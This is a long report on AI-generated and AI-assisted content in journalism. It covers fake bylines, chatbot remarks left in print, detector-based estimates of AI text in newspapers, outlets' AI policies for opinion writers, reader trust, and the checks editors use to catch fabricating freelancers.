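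Arena Group ended the partnership. In August 2026 it renamed itself Paradium.AI and announced the purchase of a company whose software turns data into news stories. In *The Company That Published Fake Journalists in Sports Illustrated is Collapsing Dramatically*, Dupré (2026) reports a third-quarter loss of $3.6 million, compared with a profit of $6.9 million a year earlier. The company blamed lower traffic, including from Google Discover. The name change came too late in the quarter to explain much of the loss.

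Ventures Media publishes Elle, Marie Claire and Forbes in Belgium. In June 2025 the Flemish broadcaster VRT found that "Claire De Wilde" was credited with just under half of that year's articles on Marie Claire's Belgian site. Two other names accounted for more than half of the articles on Elle's. None of the three seemed to exist anywhere else online, and their portraits were AI-generated. An executive called it a "limited" test by the technical team, which doesn't fit the share of articles involved. The executive also said that no editor had reviewed the articles, but a notice now attached to them says the editorial team reviewed and edited them. Both statements can be true only if the editors went back over the articles later or the notice describes a newer practice.

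At Clickout Media, which took over The Escapist and other gaming sites, the new AI writers produced stories about casinos. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, reports that an AI "ghost" also took over the byline of a journalist the company had dismissed. Waugh describes this as a tactic of "parasite SEO", which means publishing commercial material on a site that search engines already trust. A real journalist's name, like an old website, is useful because it has a history that the new owner did not have to build.

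Brown Brothers Media has done this on the largest scale. Dupré and Christian (2026) explain in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* that the company buys publications known for subjects such as space travel or parenting and fills them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month to attract readers from Google. In 2025 it claimed more than 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders cannot easily check. If the figure is right, its sites had more page views than the American public broadcaster NPR, according to AV Club's *Read This*. The founder of VegOut, one of those sites, sold it after running it for about ten years. She said the new owners had made it "just another AI-written content website".

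*A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an engineer whom Brown Brothers made up to sign articles on Space Daily. The company told Futurism that it had stopped using invented bylines in May 2026, four months before the investigation came out. But Futurism found personal essays on the company's sites signed by an "editorial team", though a team cannot have had one person's experiences.

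*That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that most of the traffic seemed to come from Google, whose news page often showed the company's stories at the top. Google gave Futurism only a generic comment before the investigation appeared. Afterwards, Google seemed to start suppressing the sites, and by 30 September Brown Brothers had stopped publishing, at least temporarily. Losing Google's traffic may have mattered more to the company than the embarrassment, but the two came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

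The method is older than this company. Wired reporter Kate Knibbs found an entrepreneur in Serbia who ran more than 2,000 "zombie" sites, including the former home of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily. *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, from the Online Journalism Awards, summarises her series, which the tracker does not include.

The fifth entry is much less serious. Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter for Cleveland's Plain Dealer, was on her honeymoon when the paper's website, Cleveland.com, published a story under her name that she had neither written nor read. The site said somebody had added her byline by mistake, and it changed the byline to that of a desk that uses AI tools. An ordinary mistake could explain the wrong name, so AI's role is uncertain.

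### The summer reading list

Marco Buscaglia, a real freelancer, used an AI agent to help produce a summer supplement called "Heat Index" for King Features, a syndicator owned by the American media company Hearst. King Features supplied it to a handful of newspapers, including the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer. Both printed a reading list that recommended books that did not exist.

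Newspapers buy supplements partly to save their editors work, so the Sun-Times inserted the pages without reading them. King Features forbids its freelancers to use AI, but Buscaglia used it without telling the company. Anyone who searched for a few of the titles would have found the problem within minutes.

Buscaglia called it "a really bad error", and King Features stopped working with him. The Sun-Times called the affair a "learning moment", according to The Irish Times (2025). It now requires material from outside suppliers to meet the newspaper's standards and carry a label identifying its source.

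Reading a submission before publishing it would not always be enough to catch a problem. The Port St Joe Star, a weekly in Florida, ran a column on the cost of the Iran war by Ervin Hoskins, one of the bylines OpenAI traced to Iran. The column came from PeaceVoice, a small think tank that regularly sends the newspaper articles. The publisher, David Adlerstein, read it and found it thought-provoking. He told The Washington Post that he had not checked who Hoskins was because he already had a relationship with PeaceVoice. Another Florida newspaper appears to have published the same column, which was still on its website when Tobitt updated the tracker.

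### Chatbot remarks left in print

A chatbot usually adds remarks to the user before and after the text they asked for, such as an explanation of its changes or an offer to do more. If a journalist copies the whole answer into an article, these remarks are included.

In May 2026 a Telegraph article about Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping contained a paragraph offering "two additional subheads" to keep up an "authoritative, broadsheet pace". The newspaper removed it and declined to comment. In July a Marie Claire Australia article about a film of The Odyssey included the sentence "This version feels a little tighter and more magazine-style". The publisher said the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, which its rules allow. The same month Bristol Live, a British local news site, published a Facebook post that ended with a chatbot's explanation that it had rewritten the text in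 a "punchy, scannable format based on our previous tasks". If the reference to previous tasks was accurate, someone there was using the chatbot routinely.

Two more examples do not have their own entries. An article on Space Daily opened with the sentence "Now I have all the verified sources I need." The Irish Times recounts that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn apologised in 2025 for a story on car sales that ended with an offer to make it "even snappier".

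These remarks are better evidence of AI use than any detector score, because a reporter has no reason to write them. They also show that nobody read the final version carefully. They are much weaker evidence of how the article was produced. The Telegraph's paragraph could have come from someone using AI to add subheadings to an article written by a human, while the one on Space Daily suggests that AI wrote the whole piece. A journalist who deletes the remarks can use AI in the same way and leave no trace, so the number of these entries mostly reflects how often people were careless.

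### Altered pictures

In May 2026 a police station in Tha Luang, Thailand, posted a picture on Facebook of officers in drag. The officers were real, but somebody had used AI to add the costumes and a female dancer. The Sun, the Daily Mail, the New York Post and several others reported that the men had joined a dance troupe to catch a drug dealer, and the Daily Star put the story on its front page. The station later posted the original picture with the words "It's AI".

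Editors who check a picture from social media usually first check whether the account is genuine, and in this case it was. The editors here could have asked the station about the picture. The tracker lists eight outlets, and each one that published the story would have made it look safer to the next, much as a freelancer's published work reassures the next editor.

In the other case, Smaalenenes Avis, a Norwegian local newspaper, used an AI tool to correct the colour of a photograph of two politicians, taken at a dinner under strong red lighting. Generative image tools often redraw the picture instead of adjusting only the colours, as conventional software would, and this one changed the politicians' faces and parts of the background. The editor, Anne Sterri Harestad, apologised and called it "an embarrassing lesson".

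### CNET's 77 articles

CNET, an American technology site, is the only outlet on the list that reviewed a complete set of its AI articles and published the result. From November 2022, its personal finance team used an in-house AI program to help write 77 short explainers. Editors produced the outlines, then expanded and edited the program's drafts. After one article drew criticism for factual errors, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41, or 53 percent.

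That is a surprisingly high share for articles that editors had already worked on. CNET said that only a "small number" needed substantial correction, and that the rest had faults such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague language. It did not audit 77 similar articles by its human writers, so nobody can tell how much of the 53 percent was due to the software. Still, transposed numbers are a serious fault in advice about money, and they are easy to overlook in a fluent sentence.

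In May 2025, someone at the Danish newspaper Politiken used an open AI tool to make a fact box, a short summary printed beside an article. The box credited an author with the wrong prizes and books. Politiken has its own, safer tool for making fact boxes, which draws on the newspaper's archive. The editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, said that nobody had checked the box afterwards, which broke the newspaper's rules.

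### What the list leaves out

A case gets onto the tracker only if someone, often from outside the newsroom, notices it and makes it public. The novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss caught the Harper's Bazaar list of the best Dutch books of 2024 because it misdescribed the plot of his own. He asked ChatGPT what his book was about and got a similar answer. If the list had described the plots correctly, he would have had little reason to ask the magazine about AI. The magazine corrected the list and put it back online without answering his question, then admitted to the Dutch broadcaster NOS that it had used AI.

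The list leans towards famous and English-language outlets. The New York Times and The Telegraph each appear in two entries. Only five entries are about outlets that publish in another language, all in northwestern Europe. The list omits Germany's scandals over Tagesspiegel and the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, as well as Dawn's apology.

The tracker also omits some of Press Gazette's own reporting. It has no entry for the eight writers on technology and finance whose existence Press Gazette questioned in 2026, or for the Quartz reporter with more than 50 stories a day, whom Waugh wrote about four days before the October update. Three more experts who appeared not to exist, whom Waugh wrote about in July, are also missing.

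Press Gazette's record also omits We News, the site with openly labelled AI reporters. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘AI correspondents’* (2026) says the site has 121 of them, including at least three with invented Indigenous identities. One, Leah Qammaniq, is presented as an Inuk journalist raised in Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic, but her articles are reworded reports from real northern newsrooms. Paul Deegan, who heads a Canadian publishers' association, said those newsrooms' only remedy is to sue, which most cannot afford.

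Different rules for inclusion would produce a very different list. Indicator's *35 notable AI fails from 2025* covers AI errors well beyond journalism but leaves out intentional misuse. If Press Gazette's tracker also left out intentional misuse, it would lose the false contributors, the fake experts and four of the five publishers with false bylines, and 19 entries would remain.

We also can't tell from the dates whether the problem is growing. The list has two entries from 2023, none from 2024, ten from 2025 and 21 from roughly the first ten months of 2026. But Press Gazette began the page in 2026 and has added older cases only as it came across them. Such articles did appear in 2024. Outrider published Goldiee's false interviews that year, and some of the essays that Business Insider later deleted also date from then.

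Press Gazette also now has a commercial interest in the subject. *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* (Ponsford, 2026) announced Made by Humans, a product for publishers worried about AI content. A longer list of mistakes helps advertise the tool, but this is little reason to doubt the entries, because most of them rest on admissions or public notices.

### How much newspaper text comes from AI

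Estimating a rate requires collecting articles without knowing which ones are suspect. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues did this for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. From 15 June to 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each newspaper's website about twice a week, collecting 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers. They ran every article through Pangram, which labelled 5.2 percent as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as mixed, for a total of 9.1 percent.

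Two of the researchers work at Pangram, which makes the detector. The team tested it on 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT's release, and it wrongly flagged five, or 0.1 percent. At that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles. But of 500 articles that Pangram classified as AI-generated, another detector, GPTZero, classified 108 as human. If GPTZero was right about all 108, and the same proportion held across the study, the AI-generated share would fall from 5.2 to about 4.1 percent.

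A detector also misses some AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* describes a standard way to allow for both kinds of error, the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

The detector flagged 9.1 percent of texts. If its false-positive rate (f) is 0.1 percent and it catches 90 percent of AI texts (s), the true share of AI texts is 10 percent. The 90 percent is an assumption, but the correction to the flagged share is small for any good detector.

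The correction matters far more when the flagged share is low. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) ran its own classifier on 300 randomly chosen items per year, from 2023 to 2026, from three Turkish news outlets and flagged about 2.5 percent as written or revised by AI. If the classifier caught 90 percent of AI text but wrongly flagged 2 percent of human text, the true share would be only 0.6 percent. If it wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of human text, there might be no AI text at all. The Turkish figure is therefore weak evidence that AI use is lower there.

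In the American sample, AI use was highest in the kinds of journalism that Press Gazette's tracker covers least. Pangram flagged 9.3 percent of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger ones. It flagged 31 percent of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish. Machine translation probably doesn't explain that figure, because AI scores tended to fall when the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages.

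AI scores also varied widely by subject and owner. Weather articles had the highest scores, and Pangram flagged 81 percent of them at Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com. Some owners disclose this kind of automation, and a weather report made from reliable data may be accurate. A publisher with a low rate can still make a very public mistake. The rate at Hearst's newspapers was below 1 percent, but Hearst's own syndicator had distributed the false reading list that May.

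Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of opinion articles at The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal that summer, compared with 0.7 percent of other articles. Most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors such as politicians and executives. Guest writers also account for most of the tracker's entries on named people who used AI.

The researchers examined 200 flagged articles from different newspapers and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human, and found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a false quotation, a wrong statistic or a misdated event, in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones.

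If 41 percent held for all roughly 9,800 AI-generated articles in the sample, about 4,000 would contain such a claim. Because the researchers checked only 100, the figure could easily be anywhere from 3,100 to 5,000. Many of the errors may be as minor as a wrong date. Even so, the tracker has no entry from those three months devoted to an American newspaper. One publication in the sample, Argonaut, turned out to consist entirely of AI-generated articles credited to invented reporters, and it is not on the tracker either.

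The sample includes only newspapers whose websites the researchers could collect automatically, about a quarter of the 6,175 on their starting list, and it covers a single summer. The 9.1 percent is only a rate of AI use, and nobody has measured how often freelancers fabricate material.

Later work suggests that AI use has continued to spread, but it does not provide a comparable figure. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) summarises a survey of more than 40,000 news articles that found a substantial rise, with local and college outlets adopting AI fastest. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 American news and opinion articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026. The number labelled as AI varied by detector, from about 151 with Gemini 4 Carbon to 188 with Pangram and about 194 with Claude Fable 5.2. The study was designed to compare detectors,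 not to survey the press, so Pangram's 19 percent does not show that the rate has doubled.

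## Where outlets draw the line on AI use by real writers

Seven of the 33 entries in Press Gazette's tracker are about real, named writers who used AI in their text. Goldiee misled editors about whether her interviews had taken place, and the false Caroline Williams misled them about who was sending the emails. A real writer who uses a chatbot without telling editors may mislead them only about who chose the words.

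Whether a writer's use of AI counts as deceit depends partly on what the outlet asked for. An invented interview is wrong at any publication, but newspapers differ on whether a writer may use a chatbot to shorten a column.

### From a ban to an AI rewrite desk

| Outlet | Whom the rule covers | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | Guest writers | Nothing "created or manipulated" with AI or editing software |
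| Financial Times | Columnists, including guests | No AI in the writing process |
| USA Today | Outside opinion writers | Basic spelling and grammar checks only |
| The New York Times | Guest essayists | No AI in developing or drafting an essay |
| Los Angeles Times | Outside opinion writers | AI for research and reporting, but no generated text |
| WUWM | Station staff | No AI-generated news; transcripts, translation and meeting summaries allowed |
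| The Wall Street Journal, opinion section | Staff | No AI drafting |
| The Wall Street Journal, opinion section | Outside contributors | AI drafting, if the argument is the author's own |
| Cleveland.com | News reporters | AI writes articles from reporters' material, and a person checks them |

The rules at USA Today and the Los Angeles Times come from a survey by Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a publication about the future of journalism. He contacted opinion editors at 24 American newspapers in August 2026. None of those who replied would accept AI-written op-eds (opinion articles by outside contributors), according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Editors with looser rules may have preferred not to answer.

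Taken literally, the Post's rule is the strictest, because it would cover spelling checkers, a kind of editing software that nearly every writer uses. Rules can also vary within a single outlet. Elizabeth Spiers, a contributing writer at The New York Times, explains in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed* that her contract forbids using AI for any aspect of writing her columns. The Times's rule for guest essays covers only developing and drafting.

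Cleveland.com takes the opposite approach. Its editor, Chris Quinn, hired an "AI rewrite specialist" so that reporters could spend more time gathering information and less time typing it up, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). WUWM, the Milwaukee station that covered the Goldiee case, does not let AI write news stories. It promises that anything else it makes with AI will carry a label or a shared byline that identifies the staff member responsible.

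Many outlets have published no rule on AI use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found public AI policies at only seven of 100 newspapers whose articles the researchers examined by hand.

### Hausmann's column

On 13 August 2026 the Financial Times published a guest column by Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, arguing that Donald Trump's tariffs had failed to shrink America's current account deficit. Readers complained in the comments that the column sounded like a chatbot. Three days later the newspaper added a note at the top but left the column up. The note, reproduced in Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article*, said that "AI was used to condense a longer draft of this column" before Hausmann submitted it, and that the newspaper's code prohibits AI in the writing process.

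The argument was recognisably Hausmann's. It relied on what he calls "dark matter", the hidden returns on American investment abroad, which he has studied for more than 20 years. Drezner (2026), in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI*, considers the breach of the newspaper's rules clearly wrong but is less sure how serious it was. He quotes Ren LaForme of the Poynter Institute, who asked how shortening a finished column differs from using AI to cut 200 words from a draft.

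In *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, Tofel (2026) doubts that the rule makes sense. He points out that Microsoft Word has long flagged people's sentences, and nobody thinks a writer should have to ignore it. But Word marks a sentence and leaves the writer to fix it, whereas a chatbot asked to condense a draft usually returns a new text, dropping some steps of the argument and perhaps rewriting every sentence that remains. Hausmann may have gone through the result line by line or barely touched it. Without the longer draft, readers can't judge how much of his wording survived.

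Editors can at least enforce the Financial Times's rule without reconstructing how each paragraph was written, though they still need writers to be honest or readers to notice violations.

### Druckenmiller's column

Eleven days after Hausmann's column, The Wall Street Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak" by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. He attacked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for buying back government bonds to hold down long-term interest rates. Bessent once worked with Druckenmiller and is often described as his protégé, so the column would have made news regardless of who wrote it.

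Readers of Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ op-ed noticed sentences such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management." The economist Claudia Sahm posted a result from the detector Pangram that classified 100 percent of the text as AI. Asked about it the next day, Druckenmiller replied "of course I used AI" and compared it to using a calculator for maths problems. According to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, he also denied that AI wrote "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

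The score and the denial may both be right. A detector classifies wording, so a writer who rejects nine AI suggestions and accepts the tenth can still end up with a paragraph that reads as entirely AI-written. The score can't measure how much thought Druckenmiller put in. His decades of betting on markets like this one are better evidence that the opinion was his.

The Journal added no note. Paul Gigot, who runs its editorial page, said that what mattered was whether an article reflected "an author's original argument" and whether the author had the standing to make it. In a follow-up column, which *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes, he argued that outside contributors are not professional writers and that many politicians and chief executives employ speechwriters. "How different is that from using AI to streamline an essay?" he asked. He suspected that Druckenmiller's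 human staff had helped him write his earlier columns.

This is a good argument for treating chatbots and ghostwriters alike, but not for concealing both. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, accepts the comparison and wants newspapers to disclose either kind of help. Tofel is closer to Gigot. He thinks disclosure matters less for presidents and chief executives, because readers roughly understand that they don't write their own op-eds. But he wants editors to know who or what did the writing and to make sure the person signing stands behind every word.

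The silence is harder to defend given Gigot's rule for his own staff, who may not let AI draft anything because readers "need to know we're not subcontracting our ideas or prose". If readers care about a staff columnist's prose, some will presumably care about a guest's too, and they can't tell from an unlabelled page which standard applies.

The calculator comparison is even weaker. Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop* objects that a calculator performs one discrete task and cannot decide what assumptions to make. A chatbot drafting an op-ed may choose the examples and supply a reason the author had not thought of. The magazine blames the editors rather than Druckenmiller, who probably assumed that an editor would speak up if AI were a problem.

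*The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some of the Journal's own journalists and their union were unhappy too because they worried about the precedent, while Gigot dismissed critics as "media hall monitors". The newsroom's separate standards let it use AI to summarise and translate articles if a journalist reviews the work.

### One rule for billionaires?

In *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*, Peck (2026) notes that many people in finance were happy to overlook the AI, and some praised it. Sahm called it "the sickest burn of 2026" because Druckenmiller hadn't even wasted his time writing up why Bessent was wrong. Hausmann had met mostly scorn, and Fortune (2026) and Drezner both see a double standard in the different reactions.

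There may be one, but two columns are poor evidence of it. Hausmann broke his publisher's rule and Druckenmiller did not. Hausmann also belongs to a profession that is trying to stop students from doing what he did. It would be fairer to compare a billionaire with an unknown writer at the same newspaper.

Those two would fare differently under Gigot's test, though. He vouched for Druckenmiller partly because the Journal had known him for years. An unknown freelancer with the same chatbot and an equally sincere opinion would have no such relationship. Relying on relationships is sensible for an editor worried about false identities, but it gives the most freedom to use AI to the writers who could most easily afford to hire a human instead.

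### Rules that writers break anyway

Bans have not kept AI text out. In August 2026, Semafor, an American news site, ran a month of guest columns from The New York Times, The Washington Post and the Journal through Pangram. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* that Pangram labelled ten of the 310 columns as AI (at least 80 percent of the text) and another 40 as partly AI.

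The Post published 17 of these 50 flagged columns and the Times at least 12, so more than half ran in two newspapers that forbid this kind of help. These counts don't show that bans have no effect, because the three newspapers publish different numbers of guest columns. Pangram puts its false-positive rate at 0.01 percent. At that rate, even one false alarm among the 310 would be surprising, though people could have written many of the flagged columns and then used a chatbot to tidy them.

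Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, wrote one of the Post columns that Pangram scored at 100 percent. It was about cheating with AI at universities. He told Semafor that the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check his grammar. He also said that detectors are biased against people like him whose first language isn't English. That worry is fair for some detectors, but he admitted using ChatGPT, and using it to refine arguments is hard to reconcile with a promise that AI had not "manipulated" the text.

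Megan Schrader of The Denver Post screens letters and columns with an AI detector, but she is certain that the newspaper has still published AI-written material without knowing it, Abu-Fadel reports. Helen Jung of The Oregonian finds it hard to justify stopping ordinary contributors from polishing their prose with AI, because newspapers already print op-eds that communications staff write or heavily edit for officials. She would still refuse a piece if AI had generated the argument or the draft.

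### "With AI" or "by AI"

Two Australian cases show how much depends on the words people use for such help. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an article by the academic Cath Ellis after she admitted using AI while writing it. Ellis maintained that she had written it "with" AI, and that it was not written "by" AI. Most editors would recognise the difference, and Gigot's rule depends on it, but either practice would break the rules of a newspaper that forbids any AI in drafting.

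The news website Crikey took down a series of articles by Jo Tarnawsky. Tobitt reports that she had used ChatGPT in the editing process, against the site's strict AI policy. Crikey's own headline about the retraction described an article "written with AI help". People can apparently disagree about whether the same work is editing or writing, which is a good reason for a policy to list permitted tasks instead of relying on those terms.

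Crikey had never sent Tarnawsky the policy, so it is hard to accuse her of breaking a commitment she was never asked to make. Removing the articles could still be right, even if she had done nothing dishonest, because Crikey had to keep its promise to readers. In that case, Crikey should state in any public notice about the articles that it had failed to tell her the rules.

Alex Preston's review for The New York Times is a more serious case because it took another critic's judgements and wording from The Guardian. It would fail even the Journal's lenient rule, which requires the argument to be the author's own. Preston may not have known where the language came from. Writers who let a chatbot supply sentences run this risk, because it doesn't reliably mark which ones it has taken from elsewhere.

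By contrast, the Marie Claire Australia reporter who left a chatbot's remark in an article had used AI only in ways the publisher allows. The mistake was failing to delete the remark.

### Does it matter that a person wrote it?

A disagreement about what readers get from an article underlies these rules. Druckenmiller thought the question about AI was irrelevant because "My name is on the piece. It's my message." The Bloomberg podcaster Joe Weisenthal went further, arguing that underlings wrote plenty of op-eds before AI without much controversy, and that in the long run the only sustainable question is whether the writing is good or bad (Nover, 2026, *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*). The essayist Abi Awomosu takes a middle position. She thinks what counts is whether the writer's own perspective and critical thinking shaped the core of the piece (summarised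 in University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026, *If It’s Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?*).

Others think writing can't be separated so neatly from thinking. Kennedy says he works out ideas by writing about them. Ingram's *Using AI to write isn't always wrong and other heresies* quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who lets AI search the web and check facts but never outline or write a column. If people find the holes in an argument while struggling to put it into sentences, a column written without that struggle may be worse even when the opinion is sincere. That's plausible for writers like Kennedy and McArdle, but less clear for an investor who tests his opinions by putting money on them.

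Hune-Brown and Carmine Starnino agree that human work is worth defending but disagree about which part of it a machine can't replace. In a conversation that The Local republished, Starnino suggests that knowing someone wrote a text gives it a kind of "irreducible value", then wonders whether he is being sentimental. He looks for a mind that readers want to spend time with, while Hune-Brown sees the reporting as the irreplaceable part.

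Cleveland.com's rewrite desk fits Hune-Brown's argument surprisingly well, since people do the reporting and a chatbot only writes it up. But his own magazine, The Local, would not allow this, because its policy requires people to both research and write the stories. He evidently wants people to do more than the reporting, even if he thinks reporting matters most.

Goldiee's Guardian essay seems like a good test because readers enjoyed it. Hune-Brown called it "a good ChatGPT piece" and could see why it moved people, but it had no value to him if a person hadn't created it. On Weisenthal's view, the praise should count in the essay's favor.

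The essay may fail both tests. If Goldiee never lived in England, its claims are false, and someone who cares only whether claims are true should reject it, whatever software she used. Its general point, that culture grows in real places, might still be true, but her experience was the evidence for it.

If she had visited all the places in the essay and then asked a chatbot to describe them from her notes, the essay would convey a real experience, as Hune-Brown says he wants, but in machine-written sentences, which he says he doesn't want. Weisenthal would not object. Starnino would miss the writer's voice, if he noticed it was missing. If she had instead made up the whole essay without using AI, a human mind would be behind every line, but The Guardian would still have had to take it down.

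Nobody knows which of these the essay was, so it is a poor test of whether human authorship matters in itself. Readers' enjoyment can't settle the question, because those who praised the essay presumably thought it was true and might have felt differently had they known about the doubts.

The same problem affects blind comparisons of human and AI writing. Albergotti cites research from Michigan in which many people preferred AI-generated text. Readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human text until the researchers tuned the models on high-quality human work, and then they preferred the AI text too. This is good evidence about how readers judge prose, but a blind comparison can't show how much they would mind learning afterwards that a memoir had no author.

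### What readers want to be told

When asked directly, most people say they prefer human work and want to know when AI was used. In 2025 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, surveyed people in six countries. Only 12 percent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 43 percent for news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI and 62 percent for news made entirely by a journalist. Just over half were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar. Many readers seem to draw a line somewhere near the one in USA Today's rule, though we can't tell from a survey answer about "some help" what they would think of Hausmann's shortened draft.

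In a 2024 survey by Trusting News, an American project that helps newsrooms earn trust, about 94 percent of respondents wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. The respondents came from the audiences of participating newsrooms and chose to take part, so they were probably more interested in journalism than most people.

Readers may want outlets to disclose AI use and still trust the news less when they do. In an experiment described in *Or They Could Just Not Use It?*, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed Americans AI-generated news articles, some labelled as AI-generated and some not. People trusted the labelled news less, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or fair. Trust fell mostly among people who already trusted the news most and knew most about journalism. The drop largely disappeared when the article also listed its sources.

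An outlet that discloses its AI use can therefore lose the trust of its best readers, even though they say they want to know, while an outlet that keeps quiet loses nothing unless somebody finds out. Being found out seems to be worse than disclosing. In experiments mostly set outside journalism, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found that people who disclosed their AI use lost trust, but people exposed by others lost more. Silence becomes riskier as detectors improve and readers paste columns into them within hours, and Druckenmiller's admission came just one day after his column.

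Kennedy thinks the penalty is deserved, arguing that readers should take an op-ed less seriously if a bank president can't be bothered to write it. Jason Calacanis, a technology investor, wanted the disclosure in Druckenmiller's first sentence. But a label that only mentions AI would put Hausmann, who says he shortened his own draft, in the same category as someone who typed a one-line prompt and submitted the output.

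Tofel proposes a more precise rule. He would credit a chatbot in the byline if it composed some of the text, as in "By Susie Smith and Claude", and would disclose substantive editing but not copy editing. Condensing an article to fit the space would need no label unless it changed the substance. He admits that there is no sharp boundary between substantive editing and copy editing, so writers would still have to make some awkward judgements about their own work.

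The Media Copilot, the site that published Abu-Fadel's summary of the Nieman Lab survey, already does something like this. The summary's first byline is "The Copilot", which the site identifies as an AI writer, and Abu-Fadel is credited as editor. According to a note, AI drafted the text and people edited it. Near the end, the summary quotes someone called Fleischer without explaining who that is. A human writer could easily have made the same mistake, but a reader who has seen the label knows to look for the original survey.

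## Checks that would have stopped the false articles, and what they cost

Disclosure rules depend on writers telling the truth. Goldiee assured The Local in writing that her interviews were genuine, so she was unlikely to answer a question about AI honestly. Editors need checks that don't rely on the writer's word. The most useful ones are old and mostly cheap, and editors did use them in these cases, though often only after publication.

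### Before the commission

An editor can first ask the outlets a writer names whether they know the writer. This takes a couple of emails and perhaps a day's wait. When Hune-Brown did it, The Walrus gave a flat denial. Opening the writer's clips is even quicker. Tobitt quotes a comment from a reader called Mike, who said Blanchard had pitched him too. When he asked for clips, she sent two scholarly papers with her name on the first page but another surname at the top of the later pages. He searched for the titles and found that other people had written both papers. His story is only a reader comment, but he also admits, believably, that he might have fallen for Blanchard if she had already had bylines in well-known publications.

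Some writers have excuses for not being able to show published work. One told a magazine editor that they had written for The Guardian and The Washington Post, but could link only to Medium, a site where anyone can publish. When asked about this, the writer claimed a "handshake deal" with the Post for a story later that year. An email to the Post could have tested the claim. The editor instead read the finished article and happened to be an expert on its subject, so the errors were obvious. The writer sent a second draft of the 3,000-word piece about three hours after the editor pointed them out.

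When an editor asks another outlet about a writer, it is more useful to ask whether anyone there has met the writer or checked their quotations than whether the outlet has published them. In October 2025, The Guardian could truthfully have said that it had published Goldiee. Even the more useful questions fail when someone is using a stolen name. Editors who had worked with the real Caroline Williams would have vouched for her, and they could have exposed the impostor only by comparing the email address with the one they had for her.

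A video call takes perhaps 15 minutes, and Robson's refusal of one was what alarmed Les Perreaux. A refusal doesn't prove fraud, since honest reporters may have a poor connection, a disability that makes calls hard or a good reason to hide their face. A successful call doesn't prove someone's identity either. The senders whom The Tyee and City AM reached appeared on camera, and a more determined fraudster could send an accomplice or use software that changes a face in live video. The call is most useful for asking about things outside the pitch. Goldiee could only repeat her pitch, and the young woman who had pitched Undark did not know what was in hers.

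Meeting in person is harder to fake, but a Toronto magazine can do it only with people in or near Toronto. Requiring meetings would be far too expensive for an international magazine like Wired, and would shut out the distant reporters such magazines most need.

Searching for the places and people in a pitch takes a few minutes. Sophia Epstein, a former magazine editor at the technology publication Digital Frontier, wrote on LinkedIn that a quick search sometimes showed that the companies in a pitch did not exist. Stories about private people were much harder to check, so she started asking writers for identification from their interviewees. Many people describing an illness or criticising an employer would understandably refuse. A forged document might also pass, as Wilson Kaharua's driving licence did when he opened his PayPal account.

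### After the draft arrives

Contacting the people quoted is the best way to check whether interviews took place, but it takes longer. If a checker earning $40 an hour spent 15 minutes on each of the ten designers in Goldiee's Dwell article, the check would cost $100, adding about 13 percent to a $750 fee. A magazine can probably afford that, but a website publishing dozens of articles a day may not be able to.

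A spot check is cheaper. If five of ten interviews are false and the checker picks two people at random, the chance of picking at least one false interview is

1 − (5/10 × 4/9) = 78 percent

If only one of the ten is false, the chance falls to 20 percent. Spot checks will therefore usually catch a writer who invents most of their interviews but miss a single bad quotation. The real chances are somewhat lower, because people don't always reply or remember, as Sally Augustin did not.

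Hune-Brown told Krichel that The Local now requires annotated drafts from all its freelancers. Honest writers bear much of the cost of this check. Someone who spends 30 hours on a $750 article earns $25 an hour, and three more hours of annotation would lower that to about $23. A chatbot can also write annotations with plausible links and invented notes, much as Stephen Glass forged notes for his fact-checkers. The annotations are therefore useful only if somebody at the magazine opens the links and calls the phone numbers.

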